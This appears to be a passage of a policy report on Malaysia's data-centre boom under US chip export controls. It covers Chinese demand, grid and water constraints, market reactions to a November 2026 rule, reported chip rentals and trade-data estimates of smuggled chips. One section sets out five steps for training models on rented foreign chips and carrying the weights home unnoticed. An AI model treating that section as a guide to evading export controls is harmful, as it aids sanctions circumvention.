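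It is hard to tell how many projects depended on such incentives. Malaysia approved 143 data centre projects between 2021 and June 2025, and only 25 of them received incentives under its Digital Ecosystem Acceleration Scheme. The Edge Malaysia values all 143 projects at RM144.4 billion, while The Vibes' *Liew* (2025) gives that figure for the 25 alone. The Vibes' version fits better with Johor's figures, since 42 projects there were already worth more than RM144.4 billion. If it is right, the incentives went to most of the big campuses. National tax breaks could explain why a company chose Malaysia, but not why it chose Johor over other Malaysian states. Johor's closeness to Singapore is the obvious candidate, because low latency matters for cloud services even if it does not for training.

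### How much of the demand was Chinese?

Chinese data centre companies were also moving abroad before the chip controls. In 2021 the Chinese government published a three-year plan that called on them to expand overseas, especially in countries that had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure investment. Malaysia was one of these countries. The Chinese operator GDS opened its Johor campus in about 2023. By MITI's benchmark, a large data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, so GDS had probably committed to Johor before the controls of October 2022.

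The controls then gave Chinese companies another reason to come. Teoh's industry contacts estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. This is the most useful figure available on Chinese demand, but also one of the weakest, because the contacts are unnamed and Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their users.

If the estimate is right and Chinese customers also use half of the electricity, other customers would have used about 550 megawatts in April 2026, more than five times what all of Malaysia's data centres drew two years earlier. Malaysia would have had a boom without Chinese customers, though a much smaller one. The export controls did not cause all of the Chinese demand either. Mustaffa notes that Malaysian data centres also host social media and online shopping, which mostly run on ordinary servers that Chinese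 companies can buy at home. These companies may want the servers in Malaysia because their users are in Southeast Asia.

The controls therefore seem to account for less than half of the capacity in operation. They may account for more of the planned capacity, since Mustaffa's anonymous former manager said operators may have reserved half of their future power for Chinese clients. He also thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the November 2026 rule.

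### Johor compared with its neighbours

Johor had room for new data centres, while Singapore rationed them because it was short of power and water. Neither hedging nor the chip controls can explain why the boom happened in Johor and not in Singapore, the closest comparison among nearby hedging countries. Malaysia and Singapore both welcome American and Chinese companies, and until November 2026 a buyer without a Chinese parent could usually import AI chips into either country on the same terms.

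Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometres south of Singapore, could have taken the same overflow, and Indonesia is at least as committed to hedging as Malaysia by Kuik's classification. Yet in September 2025 Malaysia had more than two thirds of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets, by DC Byte's count. The most likely reason is that Batam has a small island grid and needs undersea cables to reach Singapore, while Johor is on the peninsula's main grid and a causeway connects it to Singapore.

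Thailand has begun to attract some of the demand as Malaysia becomes more selective, although it is a treaty ally of the United States and is not next to Singapore. An analyst at the property company Savills told Reuters that he was seeing more enquiries about Thailand, where developers are building larger campuses. His remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that a shortage of power or permits matters more to investors than how closely a government aligns with the United States.

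Openness to both sides probably made Johor's boom larger. If Malaysia had excluded Chinese companies in 2022, it would have lost up to half of its present customers. Vivian Wong of DC Byte lists "relatively lower political friction" among the attractions for Chinese companies, along with geography and growing local demand. But Malaysia's neighbours were about as open, so openness does not explain why the data centres are in Johor.

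### Grid, water and local objections

Malaysia now has some of the problems that led Singapore to stop building. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) summarises a forecast by the research company BMI that Johor's new data centres will need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031. This would be 18% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity, up from 6% in 2026, and would absorb more than 90% of the net growth in generation. Thirty terawatt-hours a year is an average of about 3,400 megawatts, less than half of the 7,000 megawatts of planned capacity that JLL counts in Johor, so BMI seems to expect many projects to be delayed, run well below capacity or never open.

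BMI considers grid connections a tighter limit than power stations. Tenaga plans to spend RM43 billion on the grid, but major grid projects take five to ten years. A data centre takes two or three, so a developer with American chips, a customer and a finished building may still have to wait for a substation.

Bernama's *Malaysia's Data Centre Boom Tests Net-Zero Ambitions* cites an estimate that data centres could use 21% of Malaysia's electricity by 2027, but the energy ministry expects 11% in 2027 and 21% only in 2050. Even the ministry's 2027 figure comes to about 2,500 megawatts, more than twice what data centres used in April 2026.

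The government has said that data centres should pay a premium for power and water. In November 2026 it announced a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, to protect the supply to households and factories. New projects must also show that they have their own sources of power and water before they can connect to the grid. These measures will reduce Johor's cost advantage, regardless of the supply of chips.

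Johor's data centres used 9.07 million litres of water a day in late 2025, only 0.6% of the state's total, according to The Edge Malaysia. The concern is future demand. Late that year Johor banned two categories of data centre with very high water needs, which could require as much as 50 million litres a day, more than five times what all of the state's data centres were using. Some operators now avoid using drinking water. ZDATA, a Chinese company, told Reuters that its Johor site uses only treated wastewater.

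A Johor state committee set up in 2024 rejected about 30% of data centre applications in its first months because developers had not shown that they would use water and energy sustainably. The approval rate has since risen as applicants have learned what the committee wants. These rejections are not evidence of hedging, because they were not based on the applicants' nationality.

Residents of southern Johor protested against a data centre complex in February 2026. Reuters called the protests the first of their kind in Malaysia. In Selangor, the country's richest state, an opposition party has attacked a RM1.75 billion project, and the state government wants 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems. Aliran's *Data centres are driving up Malaysia's emissions* (2026) includes a map of 66 sites, which campaigners published to show how close the sites are to people's homes. State politicians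 have to respond to such complaints regardless of how the foreign ministry manages relations with Washington and Beijing.

### The shocks of January and July 2025

Sudden changes in American policy offer a rough test of how much the boom depended on chips. If investors were relying on unrestricted access to them, bad news about access should have reduced new projects.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited Malaysia to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, enough to fill only about 64 megawatts of data centre space before cooling. Johor's 11 larger projects already had a planned or actual capacity of 2,248 megawatts, according to figures Zafrul gave parliament the next month (*Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul*, The Star, 2025). The government still went on to approve dozens of projects, and data centre electricity use more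 than doubled in just over a year.

Chips may still have mattered. The quota did not cover imports by specially approved companies, so a landlord with a large American tenant had less to fear. Other investors may have guessed that the incoming Trump administration would drop the rule, as it did in May. Any effect would also be slow to show in the electricity figures, because most buildings that opened in early 2026 were under way before the rule came out. DeepSeek's cheap AI model also succeeded in the month the rule came out, which made investors doubt how many data centres the world needed.

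In July 2025 Malaysia introduced its export permit, and the press reported that Washington was drafting licence requirements for the country. Reuters reported a slowdown two months later, but if approvals fell then, they have since recovered. Data centres made up RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of Malaysia's approved investment in the first half of 2026. The permit was never likely to deter much construction, because landlords who follow the law expect the chips to stay in the country.

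Approvals weakened again before the November 2026 rule. Subtracting the first-half figure from the nine-month total leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, 42% below the average for the first two quarters. A few large campuses can change a quarter's total, and the two official figures may define the sector slightly differently. Even so, low approvals in early 2027 would not be enough to show that the rule reduced investment, because the decline may have started earlier. Companies were still applying for permits, and the Data Centre Task Force had received more than 40 applications in 2026 by mid-September, according to The Star's *Data centre task force receives over 40 applications in 2026* (2026).

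### The market in November 2026

YTL Power, the listed company that holds the data centre business of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, lost an eighth of its market value, or about RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November. This is the firmest evidence of a market reaction, because anyone can check a share price, but the fall came before the United States announced the new rule on 16 November. Investors were trying to work out how much business YTL did with its customer Megaspeed, whose ties to Nvidia's chief executive caused a scandal that led him to resign the same week. Some investors were probably also anticipating tougher controls, which the press already expected, but the share price does not show how much of the fall was due to each concern.

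Lending slowed at about the same time. Banking executives told Teoh that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres until US policy became clear, and that they expected delays of up to six months. One executive, from a local investment bank, gave little weight to data centre companies' reports that demand still exceeded supply, because without GPUs the companies would have no computing power to offer. The same banker said that no lender would finance a company if the US investigated it.

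These claims also date from before the rule, and all of the bankers are anonymous. They have direct knowledge of their own deals, but none of them would know what every bank was doing, so "about half" is best taken as an impression. The estimate that half of future capacity may disappear comes from a single anonymous source. The few people who spoke under their own names were more measured. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor and so has some interest in keeping investors calm, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but had become more selective, and that projects with mainly Chinese customers could struggle to raise money.

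The rule also came when investors already had doubts about the industry's financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). A bank that postponed a loan in November might have been worried about chips, Megaspeed, the grid or a worldwide glut of data centres. If banks resume lending in 2027 to projects with American or Malaysian tenants but still refuse those with Chinese tenants, access to chips was probably their main concern.

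Malaysia's official announcements remained optimistic. The Star's *Malaysia draws RM9.2bil in indicative investment proposals from China* (2026) reports that on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Malaysia announced RM9.2 billion of indicative investment proposals from Chinese companies. Anwar had met the companies while he was in China for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The date of the summit had nothing to do with the rule, and an indicative proposal commits a company to even less than an approval does, so the announcement is weak evidence that Malaysia was making a gesture to Beijing after asking its data centres to obey Washington.

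### Is the exemption bringing in American companies?

The November 2026 rule's exemption for American companies could shift projects from local cloud operators to American hyperscalers. The exemption is unlikely to be the reason for Google's plan to spend $15 billion on data centres and cloud services in Malaysia over two years. A headline linked from The Star's *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar* (2026) shows that Anwar was already welcoming the plan on 4 November, before the Megaspeed scandal and twelve days before Washington announced the rule.

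American companies accounted for the most approved foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, all industries combined, but the ranking changes easily. Japan led in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Malaysia secures RM92.8bil approved investments in 1Q 2026* (2026). Investment counted as Singaporean, which roughly equalled the Chinese total, may come from companies with Chinese or American owners.

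Google's $15 billion is worth about RM61 billion, roughly as much as all the American investment approved in those nine months. If Malaysia approves most of it in 2027, the American share will jump, and the jump will look like the effect of a rule that came after Google's decision.

Approval figures also might not show a change of tenant, such as when a landlord loses a Chinese company and leases the same hall to an American one. No such lease had been reported two weeks after the rule took effect, but landlords would have had little time to sign one.

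## Contracts and press reports: Chinese companies renting computing power in the region

Malaysia does not require data centres to name their users, but a company that wants to sell shares in New York must disclose how much it depends on its largest customers. DayOne (2026), a Singapore company with a very large campus in Johor, announced on 5 October that it had filed for an initial public offering. Its prospectus is the strongest evidence of a Chinese tenant in the region, because investors could sue over false statements in it.

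### A landlord's prospectus

One customer accounted for 69.4% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026, according to *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026). The prospectus describes the customer only as a technology company with a leading global short-video platform. The Information identified it as ByteDance, and few other companies fit the description.

DayOne rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt, on 10- to 15-year contracts that require tenants to pay even for space they leave empty. Tenants install their own servers, as 杨 (2026) explains in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*. By September 2026 ByteDance had booked 838 megawatts in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses, about 36% of DayOne's total bookings. DayOne says it has about 33% of bookings in the Singapore, Johor and Batam market, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026).

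None of this proves that ByteDance runs AI chips in Johor. Since November 2023, the headquarters test has required a licence for any advanced AI chips in servers that ByteDance owns. Its halls might therefore hold ordinary servers, AI chips that it rents from another company, or AI chips that someone bought for ByteDance without a licence.

DayOne's second-largest customer is Oracle, an American cloud company that accounted for about 15% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026. Oracle rents chips to the Chinese company Tencent. A landlord would count Oracle as an American tenant even if Tencent were using every machine in Oracle's halls, so a tenant's nationality does not reliably show who uses the computing power.

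Filings can also name a customer's subsidiary without naming the parent company. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, did not mention ByteDance when it filed for an American share offering. A supporting document listed Spring (SG) Pte Ltd as a significant customer, and Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, identifies Spring as ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

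### Reported rentals of AI chips

The evidence on AI chips themselves comes mostly from newspaper reports. The table lists the main arrangements in Southeast Asia, including the Jakarta and Aolani deals.

| Chinese customer | Operator | Place | Chips | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle | several Southeast Asian sites | about 100,000, type undisclosed | lease signed in 2026 |
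| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwell | planned |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra | planned |
| INF Tech | Indosat | Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell | installation under way in October 2025 |
| Moonshot | not named | Indonesia | Blackwell Ultra, number unknown | cancelled in November 2026 |
| Moonshot | not named | Thailand | Blackwell Ultra, number unknown | alleged by a White House official |

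Tencent's lease from Oracle is by far the largest. Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, summarises the Financial Times report that revealed it. The five-year lease costs about $7 billion, and Tencent is paying about 30% of that in advance. The FT said US export rules allowed overseas cloud leases of this kind.

Neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips Tencent is renting, according to Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. Over five years of continuous use, $7 billion for 100,000 chips comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour, which Downing puts at 43% below the standard rate for an H100. The low price may mean that Oracle gave a large discount for volume and prepayment, or that many of the chips are older than Blackwell. Even if they were all H100s, they would total about 1.6 billion TPP,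 more than 130 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

Tencent's Indonesian deal with Nscale is much smaller. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) chips. The $3 billion also covers Nscale's other Chinese customers, including ByteDance, whose leases are for capacity in Norway and Iceland. Nscale had also discussed a lease with Alibaba but had not completed one.

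Alibaba mostly appears in Malaysia as a cloud operator in its own right. It opened a group of data centres in Kuala Lumpur in October 2017 and another in Johor in June 2026. By November it had six centres in the country, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026). The Kuala Lumpur group opened before both Singapore's pause and the chip controls, so Alibaba must have come for other reasons. Investigators are still examining a separate allegation that it used chips through Megaspeed.

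In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi models, had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. He said this broke US export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. A Chinese company that bought such servers without a licence would have broken the headquarters test wherever it kept them, but using someone else's servers in Thailand was lawful under the common reading of the rules at the time.

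Singapore appears in these reports mainly as the address of subsidiaries and head offices. Some of Oracle's chips may be there, but there are no reports of a large Chinese AI cluster on the island. This is unsurprising, since power for new data centres is so scarce there.

The same customers also rented in countries that do not hedge. Dina (2026) reported in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* that ByteDance rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips from Nscale in Norway. Norway and Iceland belong to NATO, the US-led military alliance, and few scholars would call either a hedger. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American law permitted the rentals and an American company made the largest one, so the rentals are hard to blame on Southeast Asian hedging.

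### What unnamed sources can establish

Almost every number in the table comes from anonymous sources in newspapers. These sources are most reliable on whether a deal exists and who is involved, because there is often other evidence of these facts. The FT's account of ByteDance's dealings with Nscale matches the subsidiary in Nscale's documents. Tencent's chief financial officer, John Lo, said publicly that prepayments for computing power had helped turn the company's cash flow negative in the second quarter of 2026. The shortfall was $2.06 billion, and 30% of the Oracle lease would be $2.1 billion. The similarity could be a coincidence, since Tencent was also spending heavily on AI in other ways and the date of the Oracle payment is not public.

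Unnamed sources are less reliable on how many chips are running. A source who has seen a contract knows what the customer ordered, which may be more than the operator installs. Half of the arrangements in the table were only planned, or had collapsed, when the press described them. Sources may also have an interest in the story, for example if they are officials who want stricter rules or rivals of the operator. Naming the source does not solve this problem, because Kratsios is accountable for what he wrote but did not publish the evidence for it.

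Repeating a report doesn't add evidence for it either, since dozens of outlets may carry a story that one newspaper obtained from two people. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) is unusual in labelling the story a rumour and giving the Financial Times as its only source.

The list of known deals is also likely incomplete. Journalists look for famous companies and large sums, so a little-known lab renting 200 chips from a Malaysian operator would probably go unreported. Mustaffa interviewed a project manager who had just left a China-linked AI computing firm with a data centre in Johor. The article does not name the firm, which may not be involved in any of the deals above.

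### The engineers with hard drives

In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for building AI models. They planned to train the models on advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the trained models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The case became a well-known example of evasion, though it probably broke no chip-export rule if the engineers' employer only rented the machines.

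A company can train a model this way in five steps:

1. Engineers in China collect and clean the training data. A large text collection of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, takes up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.
2. They carry the drives to the data centre or send the data over the internet. At one gigabit a second, 60 terabytes would take between five and six days to send. Video takes far more space, so carrying it can be quicker.
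3. The cloud operator gives the engineers accounts on the rented machines. They load their program, start the training run and can watch it from China, since the progress reports are tiny compared with the data.
4. The chips adjust the model's weights over days or weeks. The program regularly saves a copy, so that a broken server does not ruin the whole run.
5. The engineers copy the final weights and erase the rented machines. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file. It fits on one drive or takes about four and a half hours to download.

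The chips stay in the data centre, and the operator can rent them to someone else after training. Back in China, the company loads the model's weights onto whatever processors it can get there. It still needs chips to answer users' questions, but each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. If engineers carry the weights home, a customs officer searching their luggage would find an ordinary storage device, and the file on it would not normally show which chips had produced it.

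None of these steps requires travel. The engineers attracted attention because they carried the data through an airport in their luggage. A company that sent the same data over a cable would have left much less for a reporter to find, so the case is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

Malaysia's trade ministry replied in June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken a domestic law, and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". The export permit that Malaysia introduced less than a month later would not have affected the engineers, since they took no chips out of the country. China's foreign ministry said it opposed coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China. Both governments thus treated renting chips as ordinary business, unless someone could show that it broke a law.

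### Does half of Malaysia's capacity serve China?

Teoh attributes the estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts serves the Chinese market to "industry stakeholders" and doesn't explain how they counted. "The Chinese market" could mean Chinese companies as customers or people in China as users. A TikTok server in Johor that sends videos to viewers in Jakarta would count only under the first meaning.

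The figure of one half also appears suspiciously often. In November 2026, anonymous sources told Singapore's *Straits Times* that half of capacity was Chinese, half of loans were on hold, half of future power was reserved for Chinese clients, and half of future capacity might never open. All four estimates may be right, but they read like guesses by people who know a share is large and have not measured it.

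DayOne's figures allow a rough check of the estimate. The company was charging customers for 666 megawatts at the end of June 2026. If ByteDance's share of that capacity matched its 69% share of revenue, it was paying for about 460 megawatts across all of DayOne's markets. DayOne's recent growth came mostly from Johor, Batam and Thailand. If half of ByteDance's capacity was in Johor, its capacity with DayOne there would be about a third of the 700 megawatts the estimate implies. Adding Alibaba's data centres and the many smaller Chinese tenants could plausibly bring the total to half.

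The known AI deals would use only about a third of the 700 megawatts attributed to Chinese customers, even if all the chips were in Johor. ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells would need about 60 megawatts before cooling. Oracle's 100,000 chips would need another 130 to 170, depending on their type, and some or all of them may be outside Malaysia. The rest could be unreported AI computing, but ByteDance booked its DayOne capacity for video and shopping, and Mustaffa's industry sources also mention social media and e-commerce. The estimate is therefore a reasonable measure of how much Malaysia's landlords depend on Chinese customers, but not of how much power goes to restricted chips training Chinese models.

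### Nvidia's customer checks and the 49% cap

Nvidia's "know-your-customer" checks, meant to establish who a customer is and who controls it, help only if they identify its ultimate parent company. A salesperson who saw "Spring (SG) Pte Ltd" on a form would learn little about the buyer without looking up its owner.

The cap on Chinese business is known from an FT report of 3 November 2026, summarised in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Five people told the FT that Nvidia had instructed its partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales staff passed this on only by word of mouth, which makes the policy hard for outsiders to verify and easy for the company to change. It applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

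The cap would have allowed very large rentals. An operator with 10,000 Blackwells could have let a Chinese lab use 4,900 of them, about 16 times the threshold that BIS set two weeks later. The cap would also have favoured large cloud companies over small ones. Oracle has so many other customers that it could probably rent 100,000 chips to Tencent and stay well within the limit, while a new operator that built one cluster for one Chinese client would exceed it. If the 49% applied to each company's worldwide sales, as the reported wording suggests, it would not have limited the Chinese share in any one country.

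The November 2026 rule soon overtook the cap. Sellers of Nvidia chips have since told cloud companies that they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report (Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). This is stricter than the law, which still lets Chinese companies rent below the threshold and exempts commercial recommender systems. A supplier that refuses all Chinese business does not have to judge which rentals are legal. A Malaysian operator that depends on such a supplier must drop all its Chinese tenants, including those that neither the US nor the Malaysian government has told it to drop.

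CNBC's report relies on two unnamed people, but there are signs in the market that support it. Thousands of B300s, another Blackwell Ultra product, have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Rental prices for B300s fell about 7% in a month, a modest drop for a market that had just lost some of its biggest customers, and Asian operators are already seeking American buyers. The drop may grow, since existing services have until February 2027 to obtain licences.

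### How much Chinese labs depend on rented chips

Tencent's executives have said that its new computing power will go first to training larger Hunyuan models, then to running them, and later perhaps to Tencent's cloud customers. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 100,000 chips from Oracle could together do the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run in under 12 days. The chips are in several data centres, which makes it hard to use them all for one run, but a quarter of them could do it in about a month and a half.

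The companies' reaction to losing access is more revealing, because they have lost something by it. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent expects Hunyuan to be delayed. At Oracle's price of about $14,000 per chip per year, $150 million would rent nearly 11,000 chips for a year. Blackwell Ultras probably cost more, so the real number would have been smaller. Alibaba is using more processors of its own design, an option few startups have.

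Moonshot seems to be among the most exposed. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company was already looking for more Blackwells to train K4, a much larger model than K3. In November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times) reported, again from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas Nvidia chips.

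If the forecast is right, overseas chips supply at least half of the computing power behind a new Moonshot model, after allowing for whatever replacements the company expects to find in China. The gap between releases would double from about six months to a year. If computing power were the only thing that took time, that would mean Moonshot had lost half of it. But some of the time goes on work that more chips would not speed up. If that work takes two months, the other four would have to stretch to ten, which implies a loss of 60%.

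The forecast may be exaggerated, since a gloomy estimate helps anyone arguing against the rule or preparing investors for a delay. Moonshot's release dates will be a better test. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so at the old pace K4 would be due around January 2027. A release after July 2027 would fit the forecast, although a much larger model might have taken longer anyway.

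## Trade statistics and estimates: how many chips were diverted

Unlike a rented chip, a diverted chip has to cross at least one border to reach China, and each customs office may record it. Those records have led to some alarming headlines about Malaysia and produced one figure worth taking seriously. Estimates of the total number of diverted chips rely more on court cases and press investigations than on customs records, and the most recent estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 equivalents.

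### What a customs record leaves out

Published trade statistics give the value of goods and often their weight or quantity, but not the model. Servers worth $10 million could hold about 300 Blackwell chips, or they could be a thousand ordinary machines at $10,000 each. Most countries classify goods under a shared system of six-digit codes. Heading 8471, for data-processing machines, covers a rack of Blackwells, a rack of ordinary web servers and a laptop. A loose AI chip counts as an integrated circuit, like the chip in a washing machine. Some countries add their own digits to sort goods more finely, but these differ between countries and are little help in comparing their figures.

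Chip trade statistics also miss chips that are shipped inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think-tank, calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips to account for what it uses, but its official chip imports are only 3% of the world total. Trade data can also overcount. UN data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a server that goes from Malaysia to Hong Kong and on to Shenzhen is counted as an export twice.

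Goods in transit usually don't appear in the trade statistics of the country they pass through. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers in a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the servers had come from one Asian country and were about to leave for another. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the paperwork described them as electric components. If the officers had not opened the crates, the servers would probably have been missing from Malaysia's import and export figures, and any record of them would have had the wrong product code.

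Trade statistics also don't include serial numbers, which can link a machine to its buyer. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, used serial numbers to match machines reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

### The surge from Taiwan

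Taiwan's export records matter most here, because TSMC makes the chips there and many of the companies that build AI servers are Taiwanese. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, took the figures from a news site, which had taken them from a post on X about official Taiwanese data.

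The data do not seem precise enough to justify the label "GPU". Taiwan's trade agency also publishes exports of "computer systems", but reports of those figures differ too. For March 2025, TrendForce puts exports to Malaysia at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware puts them at $1.87 billion, up 366% on a year earlier. They may have added up different trade codes. Both figures show a very large rise, but neither shows how many of the machines contained restricted chips.

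If all $6.45 billion went on AI servers, it would have bought about 190,000 GPUs at the average price that Megaspeed reportedly paid. These would need between 240 and 320 megawatts before cooling, depending on the model. Malaysia's data centres drew about 620 megawatts more in April 2026 than in March 2025, so all of these chips could have been installed there and still account for only part of the increase. The pace of April 2025 is harder to explain by installations in Malaysia, because twelve months at $2.74 billion a month would have brought in chips needing more power than all the country's data centres were using in April 2026.

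However, Malaysia also builds servers. According to a second report from TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro's plant there, which began shipping in late 2024, can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Processors imported for these factories may leave Malaysia lawfully a few weeks later inside finished servers. Buyers also had a reason to hurry in early 2025, because the Diffusion Rule's quotas were due to start in May. A data centre boom, a new factory, a rush to beat a deadline or a smuggling ring could each cause a surge in imports, and Malaysia may have had all four in the spring of 2025.

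### Malaysian exports and Chinese imports

Exporting and importing countries both record the trade between them, so analysts can compare their figures. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the records for servers in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

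Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler has good reason to lie to Malaysian customs about the goods or their destination, but much less reason to lie when they arrive in China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, points out that selling US-controlled chips is not illegal there. Juniewicz wrote both studies.

Legal trade can also produce such a gap. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, even if they arrive through a third place, while Malaysia records exports by the last destination the exporter knew of. If a factory in Johor sold a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sold it on to a company in Shenzhen, China would record an import from Malaysia, and Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. Until April 2025 the server could legally have contained Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed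 to comply with the export controls. Epoch estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the April ban. Less than a fifth of that trade would account for the gap if it took this route. Freight and insurance, which importers include in the value and exporters do not, usually add only a few per cent.

The timing of the gap and Hong Kong's records of re-exported Malaysian goods would help to separate the two explanations. If most of the gap arose after the H20 ban, lawful chips cannot account for much of it. A similar comparison for cigarettes would help to distinguish selective enforcement from weak administration. Malaysia required a permit to export AI chips for less than six months of the two years, so for most of the period there was little for its customs officers to catch except false declarations.

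Searching individual shipping records for named chips gives a much smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. This is less than 0.5 per cent of the gap Juniewicz found. C4ADS could count a shipment only if its documents named the chip, and most smugglers probably avoid naming it.

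### Nvidia's Singapore sales

In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, to customers in Singapore, but shipped less than 2% of its sales there, according to its annual report. Singapore came under suspicion largely because of the billing figure. The city-state has hardly any room for new data centres and could not have installed chips worth that much, so some commentators concluded that they had gone to China.

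One percentage counts sales by billing address and the other by shipping address. Suppose an American cloud company pays its Asian suppliers through an office in Singapore and orders servers for a data centre in Oregon. Nvidia sends the invoice to Singapore and the chips to a factory in Taiwan, which builds the servers and ships them to Oregon. The sale counts as Singaporean by billing address and Taiwanese by shipping address, although the chips never pass through Singapore.

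In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief told investors that Singapore's share of billing had reached 22%, and that customers based in the United States accounted for over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there. This is better evidence than the shipping figure because it concerns who the customers were, although it comes from the company under suspicion. The low shipping figure doesn't rule out diversion through Singapore. A front company with a Singapore bank account could have its servers delivered to Malaysia, and the sale would count towards the 22% billed in Singapore but not towards the goods shipped there. One per cent of Singapore's billings in that quarter was about $100 million, so even if the 99% figure is accurate, the remainder could include a fair-sized smuggling operation.

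In its newest quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) reports revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026. At a 22% share, Singapore's billings would have been about $21 billion, but this figure would be no better a measure of smuggling than the earlier ones. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. Restricted chips that turn up there will therefore usually have been recorded as sales to somewhere else, and a breakdown of revenue by country cannot identify those sales.

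### How analysts estimate the total

No government publishes a count of diverted chips, so analysts estimate it from other evidence. The most direct method is to add up the chips in known cases and then allow for undetected cases. Epoch's list for 2024 and 2025 contains about 157,000 chips, ranging from old A100s to Blackwells. To put them on one scale, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents based on their speed on 8-bit numbers, so a Blackwell counts as more than two H100s. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, most of it from allegations not yet proved in court.

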